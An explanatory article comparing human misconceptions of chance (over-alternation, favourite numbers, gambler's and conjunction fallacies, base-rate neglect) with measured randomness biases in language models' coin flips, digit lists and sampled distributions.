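# Do language models inherit human misconceptions of randomness and probability?

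## What do people get wrong about chance, and what would it mean for a model to inherit it?

Misconceptions of chance are errors that people make regularly, and in predictable directions, when they produce random events, try to recognise them or calculate with them. People who invent a series of coin flips switch between heads and tails too often. Many expect a streak to end. People also give too little weight to how common something is when they judge how likely it is, and they judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Psychologists began extensive experiments on the sense of randomness in the early 1950s and have measured many of these errors.

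Developers first train large language models, which are programs that generate text, on huge amounts of writing, much of it by people. That writing includes many invented "random" numbers, gamblers' lore and wrong answers to probability puzzles, along with the textbooks that correct those answers. A model could plausibly end up with the errors, the corrections, or some mixture that no person shows. To tell which, researchers need to know fairly exactly what the human errors are, including how large they are and what makes them shrink.

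### Sequences of coin flips

Random outcomes are *independent draws* when none of them changes the chances of the others. Flips of a fair coin are the standard example, and real coins come close. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2023) reports 350,757 flips, of which 50.0% came up heads, although 50.8% landed on the side that had faced up at the start. Randomness in this sense is a property of the process that produces the outcomes. *The consistency of the subjective concept of randomness* (Yu, Gunn and colleagues, 2018) likewise counts whatever a random device produces as randomly generated, regardless of its pattern. Six flips of a fair coin have 64 possible sequences, and each one, including six heads, has a probability of 1/64.

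Intuition goes wrong over how often striking patterns turn up. Take 20 fair flips and ask for the chance of at least one run of four or more equal outcomes. It is easier to count the sequences without such a run. Each of them is a chain of blocks one, two or three flips long, with heads and tails taking turns from block to block. Write T(n) for the number of ways to cut n flips into such blocks. The last block has length one, two or three, so

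T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), with T(1) = 1, T(2) = 2 and T(3) = 4.

Repeating the step gives T(20) = 121,415. The chain can start with heads or tails, which doubles the count to 242,830 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, or 23%. The other 77% contain a run of four or more.

The effect is stronger in longer series. *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, puts the probability of a run of five or more in 100 flips at 97.2%, and of a run of seven or more at 54.2%. People who make up 100 flips usually avoid runs of five. The article attributes this to people thinking of the chance that five particular flips agree, which is only 1/16, and forgetting that a run of five can start at any of 96 places in 100 flips.

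Researchers summarise this habit with the *alternation rate*, the share of neighbouring outcomes that differ. H-T-H-T-T-H has four changes in five steps, a rate of 0.8, while H-H-H-T-T-T has a rate of 0.2. A fair coin averages 0.5. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) collected the studies that had measured this rate and found that people who tried to produce random sequences averaged between 0.56 and 0.61. Switching more often than independent draws would is called *over-alternation*. Switching 60% of the time instead of 50% removes many long runs. A process that switches with probability 0.6 at every step produces a run of four or more in only 54% of 20-flip sequences, compared with 77% for a fair coin.

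People also see sequences that alternate too often as more random when they only have to judge them. In a 1975 experiment that Falk and Konold describe, participants rated the randomness of 21-symbol sequences on a 20-point scale, and the average rating peaked at an alternation rate of 0.60. Most comparable studies put the most random-looking rate between 0.57 and 0.65, though one that had people sort sequences into "chance", "streak" and "alternate" found 0.7 to 0.8. Tversky and Kahneman write in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people regard H-T-H-T-T-H as likelier than H-H-H-T-T-T. People expect even a short sequence to show the properties of the whole process, so runs look wrong to them.

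Kareev's *Not That Bad After All* (1992) explains over-alternation more charitably. It suggests that people try to write a *typical* sequence, with about as many heads as tails, but short-term memory lets them keep the balance only over a small window. Balancing such short stretches produces extra alternations. In six flips with exactly three heads, for example, the chance that two neighbours differ is 3/5, which matches the familiar 60%. Falk and Konold are not fully persuaded, because memory limits can't easily explain why people prefer the same rate when they can see whole sequences.

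The habit also weakens somewhat under some conditions. In a 1994 experiment by Budescu and Rapoport, reviewed by Falk and Konold, participants played a competitive game in which acting randomly was the best strategy. Their sequences came closer to chance than those of people who were simply told to be random. A minority of participants in such studies repeat too much instead. In *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, Wagenaar (1972) complained that experimenters had used such varied conditions and definitions that few of their results could be compared. The 60% is best read as an approximate figure for two-outcome sequences under standard instructions.

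People are also biased in the first flip they imagine. In *Heads or tails?*, Bar-Hillel, Peer and Acquisti (2014) found in several existing data sets that about 80% of people start an imagined sequence of coin flips with heads. They first attributed this to the stock phrase "heads or tails", but in their own experiments, small changes such as naming tails first in the instructions could reverse the preference. They concluded that people favour whichever option the question makes easier to reach.

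### Favourite numbers

People favor some digits over others. *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (Grigoriev, 2024) reviews experiments from the 1970s in which 28.4% of respondents named 7 as the first digit that came to mind and 2.2% named 1. Equal chances would give each digit 10%. In YouGov's survey of Britons, *Seven is the most random number*, 33% picked seven from the numbers one to ten. People also avoid repeating digits. Grigoriev cites a study in which 70% of participants wrote 25 digits without using the same digit twice in a row. A random sequence of that length has about an 8% chance (0.9^24) of containing no such repeats.

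The preference for 7 depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the experimenters gave 7 as an example, its share fell to 16.6%. When they asked for the "first one-digit number" instead of the "first digit", the share of ones rose from 2.2% to 18.0%. Ian Leslie, retelling the same research in a newsletter, adds that only about 17% chose 7 when the range was 6 to 15, while 28% chose 27 when it covered the twenties. The researchers concluded that people pick a number that will look spontaneous, which would explain why 7 becomes less attractive when an example makes it obvious. Choices also vary with age. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, found that adults choosing among the numbers 1 to 10 leaned towards small ones and children towards relatively large ones.

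### Small samples and streaks

Several of these errors seem to stem from the belief that a small random sample will resemble its population as closely as a large one would. Tversky and Kahneman described this belief in a 1971 paper, *Belief in the law of small numbers*. (The title plays on the *law of large numbers*, the theorem that the share of heads approaches one half as the number of flips grows.) They asked psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the chance that 10 further subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result by a one-tailed test. If the true effect is exactly as large as the one observed, the chance is a little under one half. The psychologists expected too much of small samples. The precise size of that first effect should be treated with some caution, because Peer Community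 In, a platform on which scientists review planned studies, called the original "shockingly sparse" on its methods when it recommended a replication.

The hospital problem in the 1974 article is a cleaner demonstration. About 45 babies are born each day in one hospital and about 15 in another. Asked which hospital records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys, 53 of 95 students answered "about the same", and 21 chose each hospital. The correct answer is the small hospital. Such days make up roughly 15% of the year there and 7% at the large one, because the proportion of boys varies more in small samples.

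The same belief, applied to a series in progress, produces the *gambler's fallacy*: after a streak of independent outcomes, the other outcome seems due. Tversky and Kahneman's example is a long run of red at roulette, after which most people think black is more likely. Later spins dilute the run but don't correct it. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, measured the fallacy using small payments for accuracy, first among 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and then among 308 people in a laboratory at Berkeley. On average, participants put the chance of heads at 44% to 50% on a first flip and at 32% to 37% after nine heads in a row. Participants varied, and probably fewer than half held the fallacy at all, although far more held it than held the opposite view.

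The opposite view is the *hot-hand fallacy*, the belief that a streak is likely to continue when the outcomes are independent. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported in 1985 that basketball players, coaches and fans all believed a player's chances rise after a successful shot, while game records looked much like coin flips. Later researchers have disputed whether this belief is an error. Falk and Konold trace both fallacies to the expectation that chance alternates more than it does. Someone who expects this will see an ordinary run as too long for chance, and may either wait for a correction or decide that luck or skill is at work. This complicates any comparison with machines, because a model that errs in either direction after a streak will resemble some people in some setting.

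### Probability problems

The errors so far concern how chance looks, but people also make errors when they reason about probabilities from a description in words. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) contains the best-known example. In it, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, majored in philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They were asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

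The students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller and not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the combination higher. Errors fell to 57% when the statement added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% with an imaginary $10 bet. Education helped only when the comparison was obvious. Doctoral students in decision science committed the fallacy 85% of the time when they ranked a list of eight statements about Linda, while 36% of social science graduates with several statistics courses did so when they rated the two critical statements directly.

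*Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. In an experiment described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged the probability that each described an engineer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse, but their answers hardly differed. Both sets of participants answered about 50% even for a sketch written to contain no relevant information ("a man of high ability and high motivation"). People who saw no sketch used the proportions correctly, answering 70% and 30%.

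The norm these answers violate is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

The vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the base rate, the probability before the evidence arrives. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, a test detects 90% of those who have it (the hit rate), and the test also comes out positive for 10% of those who don't (the false-positive rate). For someone with a positive result, the rule gives

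0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 = 8.33%.

Someone who answers near 90% ignores the base rate and mistakes the chance of a positive test given the disease for the chance of the disease given a positive test.

The same problem is much easier in *natural frequencies*, or counts of cases. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 test positive. So 9 of the 108 people with a positive test are ill. Counts show how large the healthy group is and leave only one division to do. They also help with conjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher percentage for the second, narrower group. When they asked instead *how many* of 100 men fit each description, this error fell to 25%, and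 to 11% among students who also estimated the number of men over 55.

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins with probability 2/3, though most people think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car. The first pick had a 1/3 chance of being right, and because the host can always reveal a goat, doing so doesn't change that chance. The other closed door therefore has the remaining 2/3. This answer depends on what the host knows. If he had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the chances would be even. Because a small change to the story can make the famous answer wrong, such changes help test whether a person or program has worked through the problem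 or only recalls it.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software around the model then draws one token and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature*, T, acts just before the draw:

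p(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens).

Suppose that, when prompted with "Flip a coin", a model gives "heads" a probability of 90% and "tails" 10% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the split to about 99 to 1, and raising it to 2 changes it to 75 to 25. No finite temperature makes the split even. Raising the temperature also makes every irrelevant token more likely. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg stopped at 1.5 because at higher temperatures the models returned random text with no identifiable coin flip.

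This is why drawing at random does not make the answers follow the distribution a user asked for. The draw is random, but it can favor some outcomes, as a roll of a loaded die does. Van Koevering and Kleinberg point out that flips are fair only if the model already assigns the right probability to each outcome and the drawing procedure preserves those probabilities. In a sequence, each flip must also be independent of the ones before it. If a model gives 60% probability to whichever side did not come up last, a long answer will be about half heads, so counting heads will not reveal the problem. But the flips will alternate about 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from a fair coin.

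The biases a model can show therefore depend on how it is asked. In *batch generation*, the model gives many values in one answer, and each value can depend on those before it. With *independent calls*, each value comes from a fresh conversation, so earlier values cannot influence it. Identical independent calls can favour heads or the number 7, but they cannot switch between heads and tails too often.

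A model's probabilities come first from *pretraining*, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The result is a *base model*. This goal conflicts with drawing numbers fairly. If a third of the people in the text who name a number from one to ten say seven, a perfect predictor gives seven a probability of one third, while a fair draw would give it one tenth. In *post-training*, developers use examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. This changes the probabilities again, and nothing guarantees that they move towards either the human frequencies or equal ones.

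Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the final answer then depends on that text. This helps with the disease test because the model can write out the counts and divide, but it may not help with a coin flip. If the reasoning settles on tails, the model will almost certainly answer "tails", so nearly all the randomness in the answer comes from how the reasoning was generated.

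It helps to distinguish *producing* randomness, *judging* whether something looks random, and *reasoning* about probability, because people can be good at one and poor at another. Falk and Konold compare production to drawing, because many people can recognise a scene that they could not sketch. Studies that gave the same participants several randomness tasks disagree on whether the results correlate. *How People Use Statistics* (2023) notes that people rank a balanced sequence above six heads even though they know that each toss is 50-50.

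Benjamin and colleagues found that the same participants gave inconsistent answers about coin flips. After nine heads in a row, they thought another head would come up about half as often as a tail. That belief implies that ten flips should produce nine heads at least 20 times as often as ten heads, because there are ten ways to get nine heads. But when they estimated how often each total occurs, their answers implied a ratio of about 10, which is correct. A model has even more room for such inconsistency, because it can state a distribution in words that its next-token probabilities don't match.

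### What would count as inheritance

A model's error resembling a human one is only weak evidence that the model got it from people. A faulty random number generator might also alternate between outcomes too often, as people do. An error should count as *inherited* only if it runs in the same direction as the human error, is similar in size, responds in the same way when conditions change, and can be traced to human text.

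The direction of a model's error is the easiest part to check and the least informative, since a deviation from one half can only go two ways. The size of the error is more informative but harder to compare, because the human figures describe groups. When 85% of a class chooses the feminist bank teller and a model chooses it in all 142 calls, the model hasn't reproduced the class's answers. Its answers look more like those of one student who answered 142 times. A fair comparison sets the spread of a model's answers against the spread across people, which is wide for several errors.

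The most revealing test is probably whether a model's errors change with conditions as people's do, because a model could imitate the main result without imitating these changes. People choose 7 less often when it is mentioned. Naming tails first weakens or reverses their preference for heads, and asking for counts out of 100 cuts conjunction errors by more than half. A model that makes these errors for human-like reasons should shift in the same directions. If mentioning 7 makes it answer 7 more often, its preference for 7 has a different cause from people's.

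The hardest part to establish is how the pattern got into the model. Researchers can search training text for it, as Van Koevering and Kleinberg did for written-out coin flips, or compare a base model with the assistant built from it. Outsiders often lack access to both the training text and the base model. The pattern might also have come from text indirectly, for instance if a model learned the general idea that random things look mixed and applied it to coins. That would still count as inheritance, but the evidence for it has to be less direct.

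A model can fail the test in several ways. Van Koevering and Kleinberg distinguish models that behave like people from models that come closer to true randomness and models that stray further from it. Models that stray further may exaggerate a human error, as when a sequence alternates 80% of the time instead of 60%, or they may make errors that people don't make, such as one that depends on how the software cuts text into tokens. A model that makes human errors to the same degree as people could be a fair stand-in for participants in a psychology experiment but a poor choice for running a lottery. The reverse would be true of a model close to true randomness. A model that amplifies human errors or adds its own is unreliable for both jobs.

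## Do models write random sequences the way people do?

Van Koevering and Kleinberg's study of coin flips is the closest to the classic human experiments. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They asked for one flip or 20, with prompts such as "Flip a coin" and "Flip 20 fair coins". They made each request in a new conversation, at temperatures from 0 to 1.5, then compared the answers with a fair coin and with published data on people. All six models date from before 2025, so the study can't show how current models behave, but later work on newer models covers fewer measures.

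Much of the human data comes in stretches of eight flips, so Van Koevering and Kleinberg cut each 20-flip sequence into overlapping windows of eight. This gives 13 windows per sequence (they say 19, which seems to be a slip). Neighbouring windows share seven flips, so the 13 windows carry much less information than 13 separate sequences of eight would.

### The first flip

Asked for a single flip, Llama 3 answered "heads" all 660 times at temperatures up to 1.0. Across all models and temperatures, over 94% of the 20-flip sequences began with heads, compared with about 80% of people's sequences. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were the least extreme. At a temperature of 1.0, 89% of GPT-4's sequences began with heads, as did 81% of Llama 3.1's, which is close to the human rate.

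The models are biased in the same direction as people, usually more strongly. They are much worse at matching how people respond to changes in the instructions. People start with heads less often when the instructions name tails first, and Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested the same change on the models at a temperature of 1.5. The table gives the share of sequences that began with heads.

| | Heads named first | Tails named first |
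|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 | 79% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 80% |
| Qwen | 47% | 91% |

Only GPT-3.5 shifted clearly in the human direction. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 hardly moved, and the other three started with heads *more* often when the prompt named tails first. At the same temperature, all of Llama 3's sequences began with heads when the prompt was simply "Flip 20 fair coins", but only half did when the prompt named heads first.

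These figures are rough because many answers contained no usable sequence. At a temperature of 1.5, the share of such answers ranged from 18% for Llama 3 to 81% for GPT-3.5, because models refused, gave instructions for flipping coins or produced gibberish. Still, Qwen's swing of 44 percentage points in the wrong direction is hard to reconcile with a preference copied from people. The models may have picked up their preference for heads from human text, but they don't seem to have it for the same reason people do.

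### Alternation, balance and runs

One of GPT-4's answers to "Flip 20 fair coins", at a temperature of 1.5, was HTHHTTHTTHHTTTHHTHHT. Splitting it wherever the outcome changes gives

H, T, HH, TT, H, TT, HH, TTT, HH, T, HH, T.

The sequence has 12 runs, and so 11 changes among 19 neighbouring pairs, an alternation rate of 11/19, or 0.58. The longest run is three, and there are ten heads. The bias only becomes visible across many sequences, because a fair coin could easily produce one like this. About a third of 20-flip sequences from a fair coin have 11 or more changes, and 23% have no run longer than three. A second answer to the same prompt had 13 changes, a longest run of three and, again, ten heads.

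Eight flips have seven neighbouring pairs, so a fair coin averages 3.5 changes between heads and tails. Someone who alternates 60% of the time would average 4.2. Most of the models averaged around 5, or 71%, even at the higher temperatures, so they exceeded 3.5 by about twice as much as people do. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4 often wrote strict H-T-H-T, while Llama 3 tended to write the slightly less regular H-T-H-H-T-H-T.

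How much the models exaggerate depends on the request, though. In a further test at a temperature of 1.0, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for bare letters separated by spaces. GPT-4 alternated 68% of the time and smaller versions of the two Llama models about 65%, not far above the human rate. When the same Llama models had to write the letters without spaces, their rate fell to 38%, which means they repeated letters too often. Removing the spaces would presumably not cause the same reversal in people writing down coin flips.

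The models also balanced heads and tails too evenly. A fair coin gives exactly four heads in 27% of eight-flip windows, and none, one, seven or eight heads in 7% of them. The models produced too many windows near four heads and too few at the extremes. People do this as well, but the human data, from a 2017 study by Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, were closer to a fair coin than any model's output. At low temperatures the two Llama models slightly favoured heads. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured tails, although it nearly always started with heads.

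Long runs were rarer in the models' sequences than in human ones. Three heads in a row, which should make up one in eight stretches of three flips, hardly ever occurred. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote too many runs of two but still few longer ones. Gemma 2 wrote too few runs of two but roughly the right number of runs of three. GPT-3.5 again differed from the rest and sometimes wrote runs of five or more.

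Frequent switching would by itself account for much of the balance and the short runs, so these should not count as two further pieces of evidence that models resemble people. Suppose a process switches with probability 5/7 at every step, which matches the average of 5 changes in 8 flips. The number of heads in eight flips then has a standard deviation of 0.95, compared with 1.41 for a fair coin. Only 26% of 20-flip sequences contain a run of four or more, about half the share for a process that switches 60% of the time.

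### How predictable the next flip is

Another way to measure structure is to test how well earlier flips predict the next one. Van Koevering and Kleinberg fitted a regression that predicted the eighth flip in each window from the previous seven, along with features such as the alternation rate and the number of runs of each length. They scored it by its mean squared error, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1. For a fair coin, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. A lower error means that the earlier flips help predict the next one.

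For a writer who switches 60% of the time and has no other habits, the best prediction gives the opposite side a probability of 0.6, and the expected error is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The lowest published prediction error for human sequences is slightly above 0.24, so people are hard to predict, about as hard as their alternation rate alone would suggest. Most of the models were easier to predict. Van Koevering and Kleinberg report an error of 0.149 for Llama 3, which is what a process that switches 82% of the time would produce. Llama 3.1 had an error of 0.248, making it slightly less predictable than people. The two models differ this much despite using the same tokens and coming from the same company, so it is risky to generalize about how language models flip coins.

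Llama 3, unlike its successor, also opened nearly every sequence with HTHH. It did so in 638 of its 655 usable sequences (97%), while a fair coin does so one time in 16. At temperatures up to 0.6, every sequence opened this way, and even at 1.5, 82% did. This looks more like a stock phrase than a mistaken idea about chance. Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for a source in training text and found that HTHH was, if anything, rare there.

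Some of the rigidity may come from comparing one model with many people. One person asked 655 times for 20 flips might also come to favour one opening, though they probably wouldn't use it 97% of the time.

GPT-3.5 comes closest to people on predictability. At high temperatures its error was close to the human figure, and its occasional long runs make its output look less mechanical. But 81% of its answers at a temperature of 1.5 had no usable sequence, up from 40% at 0, so the high-temperature result comes from a minority of its answers. Its bias toward tails at low temperatures has no obvious human counterpart.

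### Newer models and longer sequences

Evidence on more recent models is patchier. LessWrong forum user japancolorado told several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to flip a coin, and then wrote "again". Every model answered heads and then tails, including in repeated chats. The report is informal and gives no counts, and two flips are a very short sequence, but the result fits the older models' preference for heads and their over-alternation.

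Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, collected far more data, from 25 open-weight models. They asked for 500 symbols drawn uniformly at random from a pair, which could be 0 and 1 or two arbitrary fragments such as "scar" and "este". For a selection of models and pairs, they also checked whether the likelier symbol at each step was less than twice as probable as the other. For most pairs, this was true at fewer than a quarter of the steps. A writer who switched symbols 60% of the time would pass this check at every step, since 0.6 is only one and a half times 0.4. At most steps, then, these models clearly favored one symbol before the random draw.

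The choice of symbols made a large difference. Sequences of 0s and 1s had an average pass rate of 74% on a standard set of statistical tests for random number generators, compared with 46% for other pairs of symbols. Richardeau and colleagues suggest that models have seen many binary strings and learned what they look like. If models had a general misconception about chance, like those psychologists attribute to people, the choice of symbols should matter less.

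In lists of numbers, over-alternation takes the form of too few repeats. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for lists of ten random integers from 0 to 10. Lists from the base model and from a real random number generator most often contained three repeats. Lists from the four post-trained versions they tested most often contained none, at both model sizes. Only about one in 650 truly random lists of this kind has no repeats.

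Avoiding repeats also evens out how often each number appears. Among the larger models, three of the four post-trained versions used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did, so a check that only counted how often each number appeared would have ranked them as more random. People avoid repeating digits too, and West and Potts describe the models' behaviour as a human-like heuristic. However, they compared the models with a random number generator, not with people writing similar lists, so their results establish the direction of the error but not whether it is as large as people's.

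Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test of 2026 models in *One Sequence Is Enough*. They collected 5,036 lists of 294 integers between 1 and 355 from 51 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a list. It was right for 92.7% of 756 new lists, whereas always naming the most common model would have been right for 13%. With only the first 32 numbers of each list, accuracy was about 50%. A classifier could not tell the models apart if their lists were independent, uniform draws, so current models still leave patterns in long sequences that they write without tools.

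The patterns are not necessarily human ones, since the lists would be hard to tell apart if every model reproduced people's average habits. But people have individual quirks too, and Richardeau and colleagues cite research that identified people by how their made-up random numbers deviated from chance. The test also has two weaknesses as a measure of randomness. Meng and colleagues asked for numbers chosen independently "by first instinct" rather than for random numbers, and they did not control system prompts, reasoning modes or other settings, so the classifier may have partly detected differences in setup.

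### When a model can see its earlier draws

Each sequence above, apart from the forum user's, was written in a single answer. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, draw one digit from 0 to 9 per call, and listed all its earlier draws in the prompt. With this history, all ten digits came up about equally often, whereas the model's separate answers without it were concentrated on a few digits.

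However, Gu and colleagues found that each draw was negatively correlated with roughly the ten before it. The next digits tended to be lower after a high digit and higher after a low one.

In one of the histories they print, for example, the first ten draws are 4 8 2 6 3 5 9 1 0 7, which include every digit exactly once, and the next ten do the same in a different order. Ten fair draws do this with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or 0.036%, and two such groups in a row would occur about once in 7.6 million tries. The model was in effect drawing digits without replacement until it had used all ten, then starting again. The pattern loosens after that, but no digit appears twice in a row in the first 60 draws, which has a probability of 0.2% (0.9^59) for fair draws. When shown those 60 draws, the model answered 4, one of the two digits missing from the last ten.

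This resembles Kareev's account of people, who on his view try to keep a sequence balanced over the short stretch they can remember. The explanation can't be the same for Gemini, which had access to the whole list and didn't need to rely on short-term memory. But this is one of the few comparisons in these studies in which a model's error may be about as large as the human one. A longer history from the same experiment, of more than 400 draws, contains six immediate repeats, a rate of about 1.4%, where chance would give over 40. In the human study that Grigoriev cites, 70% of participants wrote 25 digits without an immediate repeat. The other 30% had at least one among their 24 neighbouring pairs, so the average rate across all participants was at least 1.25%. The model's rate comes from a single run of one model, so the evidence is weak.

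The model's reasoning contained no sign of the mistake. In the published summaries, the model correctly treats the earlier draws as irrelevant and gives each digit a one-in-ten chance. In the case of the 60 draws, the summary includes an imaginary roll of 1, but the model then answered 4. People who believe a digit is "due" will often say so, whereas the model stated the correct theory and then made draws that went against it.

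The model did worse when the prompt listed only the most recent draw. It mostly jumped back and forth between low digits (1 and 2) and 7, so the correlation changed sign at every step. Asking for 1,024 digits in one answer did not solve the problem either. The frequencies were reasonably even in some runs, but the model often produced the wrong number of digits, and in some cases the values repeated every ten draws. Models also had difficulty with simpler choices. In the matching-pennies games of *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models that could see their past moves alternated, filled quotas or stuck to one option.

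## Can a model draw a single value at random?

When each value comes from a fresh conversation, a model cannot see its earlier draws and so cannot use them to balance its choices. Seeing earlier draws had helped Gemini 2.5 Pro use all ten digits about equally often. Without them, the model's probabilities must already match the requested distribution before each draw.

This makes independent calls a cleaner and harder test than a written sequence. They are also closer to everyday use, since someone who wants a chatbot to settle a tie asks only once.

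### Fifteen distributions

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) ran both kinds of test on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model had to produce values from 15 probability distributions. The simplest were an even spread between 0 and 1, the bell curve, and a weighted coin with a 70% chance of giving 1 and a 30% chance of giving 0. The harder ones included distributions with long tails, which occasionally produce extreme values. For each distribution, a model gave 1,000 values in one answer, then one value in each of 1,000 fresh calls. A model failed the goodness-of-fit test if genuine draws from the requested distribution would have less than a 1% chance of deviating from it as much as the model's values did.

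In batch generation, the median model passed one of the 15 tests, and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. In independent calls, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the weighted-coin test.

These tests are strict enough that a model could fail and still be good enough to settle a tie. With 1,000 flips, a model fails the weighted coin test if its share of ones falls outside roughly 66% to 74%. But most of the misses were far larger than needed to fail. Five models had exactly the same error on the weighted coin, about what a model would get by answering 1 every time. On the even spread between 0 and 1, the answers of eight models would have to move by 0.15 to 0.20 on average to match the target, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answered 0.5.

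The tests are lenient in one respect because they ignore order, so the batch results show only that models can sometimes get the proportions right. Zhao and colleagues think the models do this by correcting for what they have already written.

More calls don't help. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error after N independent calls as

error(N) = Δ + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N,

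where Δ is the distance between the requested distribution and the one the model actually has for that prompt. Suppose a model should answer 1 in 70% of calls but really does so with a probability of 85%. After 100 calls, the observed share will typically be within 3.6 percentage points of 85%, and after 10,000 calls within 0.36 points. The extra calls measure the wrong number more precisely, and the 15-point error remains.

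In batches, by contrast, the error can fall at first, while the model corrects itself, and then grow again as the batch gets longer. Zhao and colleagues followed two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and in both the error grew beyond about 1,000 values. They also report that the error of independent calls rose slowly, which their formula does not predict. Separate calls have no obvious way to drift, so this rise may just be noise.

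### Favourite answers

Gu and colleagues found the same failure in Gemini and Qwen models, using 1,024 independent calls for each distribution. For digits from 0 to 9, the probability that fair draws would be as uneven as the models' answers was below 10⁻²³⁴ for every model. The best result on any of their three main distributions was Gemini 3 Pro's attempt at a bell curve, where the equivalent probability was about 10⁻⁴². The models favoured particular numbers, such as 7 and 42, and values towards the middle of a range. One Qwen model, drawing from a bell curve centred on zero, gave answers that clustered around half a standard deviation to either side. It avoided zero itself, where values should be densest, perhaps because zero did not look enough like a random draw.

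Some preferences depended more on a word's position in the list than on the word itself. When asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models leaned towards "up". When Gu and colleagues changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models leaned towards "left" and "right". The preferred words were third or fourth in both lists, so in a test that uses only one ordering, a preference for a position can easily look like a preference for a word.

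Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report the most detailed figures on favourites in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked GPT-4o for a uniformly random choice 200 times in each of several formats, at a temperature of 1.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number, 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
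| Letter, A to Z | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

Only 15 of the numbers from 1 to 100 came up, while 200 fair draws would produce about 87 of them. Ruling out the most common answer mostly led to a new favourite. When the prompt ruled out 42, GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls, and when it ruled out 7, the model answered 3 in 71%. The effect was weaker for letters. When G was ruled out, K became the most common answer, but at only 16%.

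Jang and colleagues also asked five newer models for a number from 1 to 100, and the results varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91%. GPT-5.4 used 59 different numbers and gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls. That is 11 times the 1% expected from a uniform draw, but a large improvement on GPT-4o. The improvement is uneven, because GPT-5.4 gave one answer in 46% of calls when choosing from 1 to 5.

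Later models still often repeat certain answers when asked for a set of numbers. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six systems for six different numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each, using four wordings. GPT-5.6 Luna returned only eight different sets, and 101 of its 200 answers were 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. The other systems gave their most common set in 22.5% to 68% of valid answers. In 200 fair draws, the probability that *any* set appears more than once is about one in 700. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5 had the same most common set.

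A lottery ticket is also a short sequence, since the model writes the later numbers with the first ones already in its context. The ticket GPT-5.6 Luna picks most often is, as usual, too evenly spread. Its neighbouring numbers are all at least seven apart, which is true of only 0.2% of possible tickets (C(19,6) = 27,132 of 13,983,816).

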